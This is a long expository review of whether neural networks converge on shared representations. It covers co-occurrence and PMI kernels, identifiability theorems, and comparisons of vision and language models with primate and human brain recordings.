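Suppose four events, A, B, C and D, each have a probability of 0.25. Let P(A,A) = P(A,B) = 0.10, P(A,C) = P(A,D) = 0.025, P(C,C) = 0.15 and P(C,D) = 0.05. By symmetry, B behaves like A and D behaves like C. The chance level for any pair is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the PMI of A and B is ln(0.10/0.0625) = 0.47.

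| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| C | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.88 | −0.22 |
| D | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.22 | 0.88 |

The rows for A and B are identical, so the learner would give them the same vector. They may be quite different events, but co-occurrence doesn't distinguish them. C and D get different vectors because each occurs mostly with itself.

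Without the constant, the entries of the table couldn't all be inner products of four vectors. They add up to −4.1, but the inner products would add up to the squared length of the vectors' sum, which can't be negative. Adding at least 0.26 to every entry solves the problem. If 60 percent of the pairs are positive, for example, the constant is 0.41 and suitable vectors exist.

Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one word. Whenever A and C occur together, so do their pictures and their words. Pictures and words therefore have the same joint probabilities and the same PMI table. A learner with only pictures and a learner with only words would end up with the same kernel if they had the same share of positive pairs.

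This changes if a single word, E, covers both C and D. The probability of E is 0.5, and the probability of E with E is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40, so its PMI with itself is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. Its PMI with A is ln(0.05/0.125) = −0.92, as before. Both learners still separate A and B from C and D. But the picture learner has 0.88 for C with C and −0.22 for C with D, while the word learner has 0.47 for both and so can't distinguish C from D. More text of the same kind or a larger network wouldn't restore the distinction. Real captions also merge things that look different, which may be one reason image and text networks agree better on categories than on the items within them.

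Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours by counting how often colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs. They computed the PMI values and positioned the colours in three dimensions to match them. The layout roughly resembled both human colour perception and the arrangement of 20 colour words in language models. Colour is a favourable case, though, because a colour word matches a patch of colour far more closely than most captions match their pictures.

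### When equal outputs force equal representations

The co-occurrence result depends on a particular way of training. Identifiability theorems, which establish when a model's outputs determine what is inside it, also cover ordinary classifiers and language models that predict the next token. In such a network, the last layer turns an input x into a vector f(x), and each possible output y has a vector g(y) of its own. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). For any two outputs,

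ln[p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)).

Roeder and colleagues consider a second network, with vectors f′ and g′, that gives every output the same probability as the first. The left side of the equation is then the same for both networks, so

f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) = f′(x)·(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)).

Every pair of outputs gives one such equation. If both last layers have M units, M pairs are enough to solve for f(x), provided their difference vectors are linearly independent in each network. The solution is f(x) = A f′(x), where the invertible matrix A is the same for every input. Having M independent difference vectors requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have enough. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has 768 units in its last layer and about 50,000 tokens.

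The theorem implies only that the two networks share information that a linear readout can use. Their kernels can still differ, because a linear map can change the kernel. The theorem also covers only the last layer. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were indeed more closely related than three earlier layers. And two networks will have equal outputs only if they have learned the same probabilities, so shared data is again part of the explanation.

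Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs guarantee much less about how similar their representations are. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is close to what training usually minimises. Suppose one classifier represents trucks between cars and ships, while another represents them between cars and horses. If both are almost certain of the same label for every picture, their probabilities will be nearly identical. For a picture of a truck, the arrangement affects only whether "ship" or "horse" gets the larger of two tiny probabilities, which hardly changes the KL divergence.

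The paper proves that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the two representations. In a simulated pair of networks, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001. The truck example comes from two real classifiers with almost equal test losses and a correlation of 0.55. However, their last layers had only two units, and their KL divergence was about 1.1. They are better evidence that networks with equal performance can have different representations than that networks with nearly equal outputs can.

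A stricter measure of output similarity restores the guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare networks' logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities. They prove that if the logits are close enough, the representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits if no output's probability is too close to zero, but the limit is very loose. With 50,000 possible tokens, the formula multiplies the divergence by at least 23 million. This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Students trained to minimise KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear readout could find in the teacher. Training on logits preserved these concepts better.

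*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* treats world models as abstract machines and proves that machines with the same simple behaviour can have very different structures if nothing restricts their form. If the machines are linear and as small as possible, a small difference in behaviour implies a proportionally small difference in structure. So here too, similar behaviour implies similar structure only when the kind of solution is restricted. It is an open question whether trained networks contain machines of the restricted kind.

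### Fractured representations

These theorems allow earlier layers to differ, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how great the difference can be. The researchers started with a network that drew a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants, each drawn by a small network that turned a pixel's position into a colour. They then trained a second network of equivalent architecture to draw the same skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The skulls drawn by the two networks looked identical.

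Each unit's activations across the pixels also form a picture, so the researchers could follow how the networks built the skull. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the earlier layers showed a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides became symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network might narrow the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single regularity, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

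The researchers tested whether the trained network was just as orderly along directions that mix many units. They checked the main directions of variation and also changed the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained.

The skull is a problem for the simplicity hypothesis, because a tidier solution existed for the same architecture and training didn't find it. It is weaker evidence against the argument from many tasks, because drawing one skull is a single narrow task. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might do better by representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. The breeders' taste for symmetry may also have helped the evolved network. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents chose the images instead, and a skull they evolved also changed smoothly when its network was disturbed. Human choosers therefore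 don't seem essential, although the agents may have picked up human tastes from their training data.

Evidence from large models is more ambiguous. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have a single procedure for adding or enough separate ones to cover both cases, and correct answers can't show which. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ when someone intervenes in the process that produces the data.

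Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to a network that had already learned all seven tasks. The network could use the new cities in the other tasks if it had learned about them through angles, but not if it had learned about them through distances. Either its tasks did not all draw on one map, or further training failed to update the map properly. Either way, training on many tasks had made networks agree about the cities they knew without ensuring that they could incorporate new ones.

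### Relations in the data and access to reality

Huh and colleagues interpret convergence as progress towards a model of reality. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but objects that the mathematics contains only relations, and that neither a kernel nor the co-occurrence table requires a deeper reality for the networks to approach. It prefers an account based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful groupings held together by overlapping resemblances. On this account, pictures and words match because people use them together in a physical world, and the shared geometry is a snapshot of practices that keep changing.

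Ramidi and Scharp separate the claim that networks share a structure from the claims that this structure is accurate and that it captures what is fundamental. Their best counterexample is the word for dragon, which is close to the words for serpent and monster in both English and Portuguese. Pictures of dragons also resemble pictures of serpents, even though dragons don't exist. Even an accurate description may not capture anything fundamental. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to one that has been in warm water, so "hot" partly describes the person.

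It can also be unclear what a single representation stands for, a problem *The Concept of Representation in ML* takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a pattern of activations occurs in response to dogs and also to horses in poor light, it might represent dogs, in which case the horses are errors, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse". Two networks that responded this way would have matching kernels on either interpretation. The paper suggests looking at what the rest of the network uses the pattern for, which similarity scores don't measure.

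The best reply is that the relations in the data have causes. Ramidi and Scharp make most of this argument, although they reject the platonic interpretation. People tend to write "mountain" near "trail" because they experience mountains and trails together, so a network that learns the pattern in the words has learned something about the world. Photographs are linked to the world in a partly different way, since light determines most of what they contain once someone has pointed the camera. The argument also covers dragons, because people draw them with the features of real animals.

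This reply convincingly defends the claim that networks learn about the world as people experience and record it. It does not support the claim that networks learn what is fundamental, but Huh and colleagues may not need that claim, since they allow that an "event" in their argument could be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no further physical meaning.

Park's cities are a rare case in which the true layout is known. The network trained on all seven tasks had seen only answers to questions about numbered cities, but its main directions of variation showed a recognisable map of the world, so relations between the cities were enough to recover their layout. However, Park had computed every answer from the cities' coordinates, whereas people decide what to record in text and photographs.

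## Vision models compared with the visual brain

Most image networks learn from photographs that people chose to take, and their agreement with each other may partly reflect this shared data. A monkey's visual system developed without those photographs, so if its activity resembles an image network's, overlapping training data can't fully explain the resemblance.

### Ten years at about half

The modern comparison began in 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks optimised to recognise objects could predict the responses of neurons in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They used neural data only to fit the final regression from the networks' activity to the neurons' responses. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons better. In 2018 researchers launched Brain-Score, which The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes as a set of benchmarks,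 such as neural recordings, with a leaderboard of models. If better object recognition had continued to bring better neural predictions, ordinary progress in computer vision would have kept producing better models of the brain.

Vision networks explain only about half of the variance in responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and scores have been near this level for ten years, according to *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026). In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that resemblance to primate vision was levelling off, and in some cases falling, as networks reached or passed human accuracy. According to Mineault, the decline starts at about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet and affects the match with human judgements as well as with neurons. He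 also cites Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), who found that more training data kept improving the match with behaviour but not with neurons. Their study and that of Linsley and colleagues seem to disagree about behaviour, but neither gives much reason to expect that larger datasets alone will close the gap in IT.

In the earliest visual areas, learning seems to matter even less. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and V2 comes next. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) compares several models of both. Hand-designed filters, tuned to the angle and spacing of stripes, predicted V1 much better than any learned network, and ordinary supervised training improved only modestly on random weights. Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with small changes designed to make it fail, helped more in both areas.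 AlexNet, a 2012 network design, ranks third of 450 models on Brain-Score's V2 leaderboard when trained this way, although many later networks are far more accurate.

### What raises the score

Existing networks differ in size, data and objective all at once, so comparing them can't easily show why some match the brain better. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training eight versions of one vision model, DINOv3, which learns without labels. They compared these versions with fMRI scans of eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four others. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, so it locates activity less precisely than fMRI but times it much better.

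Besides an ordinary encoding model, the researchers used two measures of whether the network's layers follow the same order as the brain's stages of processing. The spatial score is the correlation between a brain region's distance from V1 and the depth of the layer that best predicts its activity. The temporal score is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time at which it best predicts the MEG signal. For the fully trained network, the spatial score was about 0.4 and the temporal score was about 0.96. Deeper layers matched later brain responses, but layer depth corresponded much less closely to distance from V1, which is itself only a rough guide to a region's place in the brain's hierarchy.

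Training greatly raised the encoding score. For the largest network, with 7 billion parameters, the correlation averaged over voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. The best voxel reached 0.45, but the averages are low, presumably because many voxels respond little to pictures.

Size had a smaller effect. Four networks with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, in order of size, so a roughly fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by only about 11%. Most of the improvement was in higher-level regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, with little in V1 and V2. These results are compatible with the plateau that Linsley and colleagues describe, because a larger network with the same objective and data can get slightly closer to the brain even if the most accurate networks in general do not.

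The most informative comparison about causes used three networks of the same size, each trained on 10 million images: one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures, and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the brain during training, so a network can develop some brain-like representations without training on images of everyday objects such as dogs or chairs. But the network trained on photographs scored highest on all three measures, and it had an advantage even in V1.

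Raugel and colleagues suggest that the network trained on human photographs scored higher because photographs resemble what human brains normally see. But the test pictures were also ordinary photographs, a kind of image the other two networks had never encountered. Their lower scores could partly reflect this unfamiliarity rather than a lasting difference in what they had learned. The experiment therefore supports both sides of the argument about causes, since some similarity arises without human photographs and training on them increases it.

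During training, the network's match with V1 and V2 reached half its final level early, while its match with prefrontal regions took longer. Across the 15 regions the researchers selected, the time to reach half the final level correlated at 0.91 with a region's distance from V1 and at 0.88 with how much its surface grows between infancy and adulthood. These correlations don't establish that the network develops as a child's brain does, because the sample of regions was small and the researchers scanned only adults. Regions far from V1 also differ from it in thickness, insulation and speed, so the correlations can't show which property matters.

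A network's task can affect which brain regions its activity matches. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that a video model's activity matched the visual cortex better when the model was generating what comes next than when it was reconstructing what it had seen. The advantage was mainly in higher-level visual areas, while activity during reconstruction matched lower-level areas.

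### Human judgements of similarity

Researchers can also compare networks with people without recording brain activity. For example, in the odd-one-out task that Mahner and colleagues used, a person picks the odd one out of three pictures, and researchers test whether the distances between the network's representations of those pictures imply the same choice.

People can group objects at several levels, for instance as spaniels, dogs or animals. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that vision networks don't capture all of these levels accurately. They first trained a teacher network to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to adjust the representations of several existing vision networks. The adjusted networks matched human judgements better at different levels of abstraction and performed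 better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

This is mixed evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis. If the human arrangement helps a network generalise, it probably captures something useful about the world, and training should favour it in capable networks. But these networks were already among the best available and had not learned all of it. The improvement came from human judgements, which a system trained far from human data would lack.

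### A geometry that people share

One standard for judging a network is how closely two people's brains resemble each other. Measuring this usually takes shared stimuli, because researchers need to know which responses correspond. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, removed that requirement. They adapted the idea behind vec2vec, which translates between text models without matched examples, to fMRI scans of eight people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs, most of them different for each person. The method has four steps:

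1. For each person, train an encoder to give similar vectors to scans of the same picture taken on different occasions. It uses no data from other people or from AI models.
2. Sort each person's vectors into clusters, and match one person's clusters with another's by comparing how the clusters are arranged.
3. Use these matches to estimate a rotation from one person's space to the other's, and refine it repeatedly by looking for nearest neighbours.
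4. Combine the rotations between pairs of people so that all eight fit into one common space.

A rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so the method can succeed only if the two spaces already have nearly the same shape. The researchers tested it on 515 pictures that every participant had seen but that weren't in the training data. They took one person's response to a picture and looked for the closest response among another person's 515 responses.

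| Comparison | Trained on matched pairs? | Closest response is to the right picture |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person, raw scans, no alignment | No | 0.7% |
| Person to person, rotation | No | 78% |
| Person to person, common space for all eight | No | 82% |
| Person to person, best supervised map | Yes | 89% |
| Vision model to person, best rotation | Yes | 29% |
| Vision model to person, best regression | Yes | 51% |

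Chance is about 0.2 percent. The rotation found without matched pictures did almost as well as maps fitted with them, which is strong evidence that the eight spaces have a similar shape. The common space also preserved information about the original scans. Predictions of one person's voxel responses from another person's vectors were about 81 percent as accurate, measured by correlation, as predictions from that first person's own vectors.

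The vision models did worse even though the researchers had fitted them to each person's brain using thousands of matched examples. Their performance also dropped much more when the mapping could only rotate their representations than when a regression could stretch them. So the models seem to contain much of the relevant information but arrange it differently from the brain.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used only each model's final layer, while every person's scans had passed through an encoder with the same design and objective. They acknowledge that the encoder may have made the human spaces more alike than the brains themselves are. They also note that finding the right picture doesn't prove that all the distances match. The correlation between two people's distances averaged 0.63, which is only a partial match.

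### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model doesn't penalize a network for parts that don't help predict the brain. Suppose a network has two independent units, one for the kind of animal in a picture and one for the texture of the ground, while the only neuron recorded responds to the kind of animal. The network predicts the neuron perfectly. In the other direction, the neuron predicts the first unit perfectly and the second not at all, so it explains half of the variance when averaged across the two units.

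Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar call this second measurement reverse predictivity. They introduced it in the August 2025 preprint *Reverse Predictivity* and published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 25 March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier report on the project, gives the number of recording sites as 288, across the IT cortex of two macaques.

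The best models explained about half of the variance in the monkeys' responses, as in earlier work, but many of the same models' units could not be predicted from the neurons. Regression between the two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions. This suggests that the failure to predict the models' units was not just due to the small sample of 288 IT sites. If the units were like a further sample of IT neurons, the sites should have predicted them too.

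The units that IT recordings fail to predict could still resemble neurons elsewhere in the brain. For example, a late layer of a network might carry details that the brain processes in earlier visual areas, and recordings from IT would miss them. The result therefore shows only that these layers contain a good deal that IT doesn't seem to represent.

Muzellec and Kar divide a network's units into common ones, which neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) predict well, and unique ones, which they don't. The researchers also had 80 people identify objects in the same pictures, and compared the best-predicted tenth of a network's units with the worst-predicted tenth. The best-predicted units better explained which pictures people and monkeys found difficult, and this held for four quite different network designs. So the units that resemble IT are also the most relevant to how primates recognise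 objects, and the rest may help the network do its task in some other way.

Mineault suspects that many of the extra dimensions are brittle features, which work on ordinary pictures but fail when the pictures change slightly. Networks trained to resist such changes had higher reverse predictivity, which supports the idea. He also explains how the extra dimensions fit with Chen and Bonner's (2025) finding that networks and brains share a small number of universal dimensions. Their method mainly registers the directions in which activity varies most, so a network could share those with the brain and still have many minor dimensions of its own.

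The asymmetry can change. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) changed how a network spreads its activity over different directions. When the directions are ranked by how much activity varies along them, the variance along the i-th direction typically falls off roughly as 1/i^α. A larger α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The researchers added a term to the training objective that pushed α towards a chosen value, and tested the network on recordings from 168 sites in macaque IT.

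In the group with the largest α, reverse predictivity rose from 12 to 29 percent. A combined score for both directions, 2FR/(F + R), where F is forward and R is reverse predictivity, rose from about 20 to 31 percent. Together, these figures imply that forward predictivity fell from around 60 to about 33 percent, a larger loss than the modest one Kostousov and colleagues describe. Rounding makes the estimate of 60 very uncertain, and averages over several networks needn't fit the formula exactly, but the network appears to have become easier to predict partly because its own predictions got worse.

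The best α was between 1.2 and 1.6. Measurements of visual cortex in mice and monkeys give a value of about 1, so copying this property of the brain did not produce the closest match. The experiment used one network design, one layer and one set of recordings, and the extra training term may have changed other things besides α.

Regression can also hide differences in how individual units behave. Human visual cortex has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and image networks have units with similar preferences. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that these units lack the stable response patterns of the brain regions. The researchers fitted encoding models without any of the selective units, then with only those units, and concluded that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the corresponding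 brain regions. A regression can evidently predict a face region's response from units that have no particular preference for faces.

Vision models also differ from the brain in what their neurons encode. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) report in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* that IT encodes an object's position in coordinates that match its perceived position, and that current vision networks don't.

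### Images designed to tell models apart

Ordinary photographs are poor tests for distinguishing models because so many of their features occur together. A fire engine, for example, is red, shiny, boxy and usually on a road, so a model that relies on colour and one that relies on shape will predict much the same response to it. Researchers have therefore begun to make images for which the models' predictions differ.

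Model metamers are one example, named after metamers in colour vision, which are lights that can look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. To make a model metamer, researchers start with noise and adjust the pixels until the activations in one layer match those for a photograph, say of a dog. All later layers then respond as they would to the photograph, so the network labels the new image a dog. If the network ignores the same differences that people do, a person should see a dog as well.

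Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a network's metamers, which are synthetic images or sounds that produce nearly the same activations in the network as a natural one. In *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), they reported that people often couldn't recognise metamers made from the late layers of vision and hearing networks. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable but did not eliminate the problem. How well a network predicted brain responses did not explain how recognisable its metamers were.

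The same study also complicates claims that networks converge. When people couldn't recognise one network's metamers, other networks generally couldn't either. Each network had apparently learned to ignore differences that the others did not. Similarity scores on photographs would not reveal this, because photographs rarely vary in those ways.

Metamers require large changes to an image, but very small changes can also expose a mismatch. In *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, all the encoding models for high-level visual regions predicted responses to new photographs well, with correlations above 0.46. The researchers then altered each pixel by at most 3 steps on a scale of 255, which people can't see. Every model's predictions were highly sensitive to these alterations and often changed dramatically. The models differed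 much more in this sensitivity than in accuracy (a normalised variance of 0.025 compared with 0.002).

The test assumes that the brain's response stays about the same when a person sees no change, which is plausible for high-level regions but needs checking. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that models trained to resist small changes vary their responses along brain-like directions, while standard models do not. Adversarial training has now helped with V1, V2, reverse predictivity, metamers and small perturbations, a more consistent record than that of larger size or higher accuracy.

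Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped introduce RSA, recommends choosing images on which the models disagree. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), he gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models all classify normal digits almost perfectly, so researchers can't use those images to choose between models. They can instead generate an ambiguous image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, so that at least one must be wrong, and then ask people what they see.

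An experiment at Harvard extended this approach from people's answers to the activity of individual neurons. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (May 2025), Prince, Wang and colleagues started from a neuron's encoding model. The model's regression weights define a direction in the network's activation space along which the predicted response increases. They altered an image so that the network's activations moved in this direction. If the network represents what actually drives the neuron, the neuron's firing should change as predicted.

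The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (29 October 2026) reports that leading models that had appeared equally good at predicting neurons' responses differed in how well their images controlled those neurons. For each neuron, the team used the models to generate series of images meant to produce 11 different firing rates, some far beyond its normal range, and then recorded its responses while monkeys viewed the images.

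This test is demanding because a model has to identify what changes a neuron's firing and by how much. Failure at the extreme rates wouldn't necessarily mean that a network's representation is poor, because linear regression doesn't account for a neuron's maximum firing rate. But the same limit applies to every model, so it can't easily explain why some did better than others.

### The dispute over prediction

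Predicting how neurons respond to new pictures is still a fair first test, because a model that fails it is wrong about something and can be ruled out. Most of the harder tests also involve prediction. The Harvard team predicted firing rates, and Kriegeskorte's method predicts what people will see. These experiments are best understood as objections to relying on photographs, and on regression in one direction, rather than to prediction itself.

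A predictive model can also be a step towards an explanation. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a 2026 *Nature* study by Benjamin Cowley and colleagues on V4, an area between V2 and IT. They built a large, highly predictive network by alternating between recording from monkeys and training the model. They then looked for much smaller networks that could still predict the neurons' responses, because researchers have a better chance of understanding smaller networks.

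In a November 2026 debate published in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault discussed whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body too (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026). The rise of foundation models of the brain, large networks trained directly on brain data, prompted the debate. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on these models. Meta released one in March 2026 that predicts brain responses to almost any sight or sound. According to Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), researchers can use it to test theories without human subjects.

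The success of a model trained to resemble the brain wouldn't be evidence of convergence. The model might not provide much understanding either. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts these models with Newton's laws, which are compact enough that we can use them to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. A network with a vast number of parameters may have no comparable summary.

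Mineault starts from the platonic representation hypothesis and thinks convergence between capable networks and brains should be the default expectation, which makes the divergences the most interesting thing to study. He argues that the evidence is against the hypothesis holding exactly, since scores have stalled and networks have dimensions that IT lacks, so neuroscientists can't just wait for better AI models. The gaps might reveal constraints specific to brains, and perhaps why brains are more robust.

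Vision models and the brain may learn differently. An MIT article, *How visual learning happens in the brain*, describes a study by Lynn Sörensen, James DiCarlo and Kar in which monkeys and a network with a brain-like design learned to identify the same objects. As the network improved, its reorganisation closely paralleled changes in the monkeys' brains. But similar changes can result from different learning rules. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared these signals with human brain activity and found that neither their order nor their location fitted what a biologically plausible version of backpropagation would produce. They concluded that networks and brains may share representational content but probably learn it by different mechanisms.

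Networks also match brain activity less closely when the animal is performing a task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two macaques, which saw the same 1,320 images during passive viewing and during an object-recognition task. The researchers expected a better match during the task because the networks were also optimised to recognise objects, but the match was worse. They attribute this to recurrent processing, in which signals loop back through the visual system instead of passing through it once. Most recordings come from passive viewing, so brain scores based on them may overstate how closely networks match the brain of an animal that is using its vision to perform a task.

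## Language models compared with the brain's responses to language

Studies of language need human subjects, and recordings from people are much noisier than electrode recordings from monkey IT cortex. Nevertheless, the boldest claim of a match between models and brains comes from language. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) reported in *The neural architecture of language* that the best language models explained nearly 100 percent of the explainable variance in people's brain responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better, while skill at other language tasks made no difference. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

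### The case for a predicting brain

The study compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. Some participants read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner. Others read separate sentences word by word while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded their responses (electrocorticography, or ECoG). A third group listened to five-minute stories in a scanner. The models ranged from static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, to transformers, which give it a vector that depends on its context. Transformers are the design behind current language models.

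For each model, the researchers fitted encoding models to areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords, and kept the best layer. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest overall. It came close to the noise ceiling for the passages and the separate sentences, but reached only 32 percent of it for the stories. Across models, next-word accuracy correlated with the brain score at 0.44, but not significantly for the ECoG data alone. Accuracy on a set of other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was unrelated to the brain score. Next-word accuracy also correlated at 0.67 with how well a model predicted the time 180 people took to read each word of a story.

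The argument, like the earlier one about vision, is that if networks become more like the brain as they get better at a task, the brain may have been shaped by the same task. But the models differed in many ways besides next-word accuracy, so a correlation of 0.44 across them can't show that prediction is the cause.

The "nearly 100 percent" score also covers only a small share of the variance in the recorded signal. The noise ceiling for the passages was a correlation of 0.32, so a perfect score meant explaining about a tenth of the variance. For the ECoG data the ceiling was 0.17, or about 3 percent of the variance. Quite simple properties of the text might be enough to reach ceilings this low.

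Even with random weights, before it had learned anything about language, GPT-2 XL averaged about 51 percent of the ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer design might itself be brain-like.

### What simple features explain

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets and found that earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, which often put neighbouring sentences in different sets. Each passage had three or four sentences on one topic, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. fMRI signals change slowly, so images from the same passage tend to be similar whatever the sentences mean. A regression could therefore predict the test images well just from which passage each sentence came from.

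To measure the effect, the researchers built a predictor that contains no information about language. Each sentence gets its own unit, and a blurring step spreads some of that unit's activation to the other sentences in the passage. In a passage of three sentences, the sentence vectors might be (1, 0.6, 0.1), (0.6, 1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 1), with zeros for every sentence outside the passage. With random splits, this predictor beat GPT-2 XL. It also accounted for 82 percent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one passage experiment and 63 percent in the other.

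Feghhi and colleagues then kept each passage entirely in either the training set or the test set. The ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers roughly reversed, with the middle layers going from worst to best. The model now explained only 3 to 4 percent of the variance in the signal, and much simpler features could explain most of that.

| Features, added one at a time | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance, first experiment | Second experiment |
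|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Which sense of a word applies | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Sentence length and position also accounted for 98 to 100 percent of what the untrained GPT-2 XL explained. A random network can carry information about length because some of its units have outputs that are positive on average, so adding up the vectors of all the words gives larger totals for longer sentences. GPT-2 also adds a different vector at each position in the text, which marks position even when the vectors are random. The untrained model's scores for these passages are therefore not evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

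In the ECoG data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 percent of the variance that the trained model explained. Activity rises over a sentence, which could reflect the brain building up the sentence's meaning, but a model can predict this rise just by counting words. For the stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance once the researchers kept each story whole.

Kauf and colleagues had already concluded in 2024 that word meanings contribute more than grammar to the match between GPT-2 XL and the brain. Feghhi and colleagues point out that this study also split the passages at random. A match based on word meaning differs from one based on sentence length, because a model and a brain that both treat "dog" and "wolf" as similar share some structure. But static embeddings also have this structure, so it is not evidence that brains and transformers process sentences in the same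 way. Context might matter more in datasets with many hours of recordings per person, which Feghhi and colleagues did not analyse.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, gives some evidence that learning from language matters. Parra compared 19 text-trained transformers with three similar models trained on proteins, using the 243 sentences of the second passage experiment. The protein models showed no match with the brain responses, so training a transformer to fill in gaps in sequences isn't enough to make it resemble the brain. The protein models most obviously lacked word meaning. Removing word-order information from the text models also lowered their scores, which Parra takes as a sign that sentence structure matters. However, this also removes a clue to a sentence's length, and length and position alone had predicted the responses to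 these sentences almost as well as GPT-2 XL (an R² of 0.031 compared with 0.037).

### Prediction as an explanation

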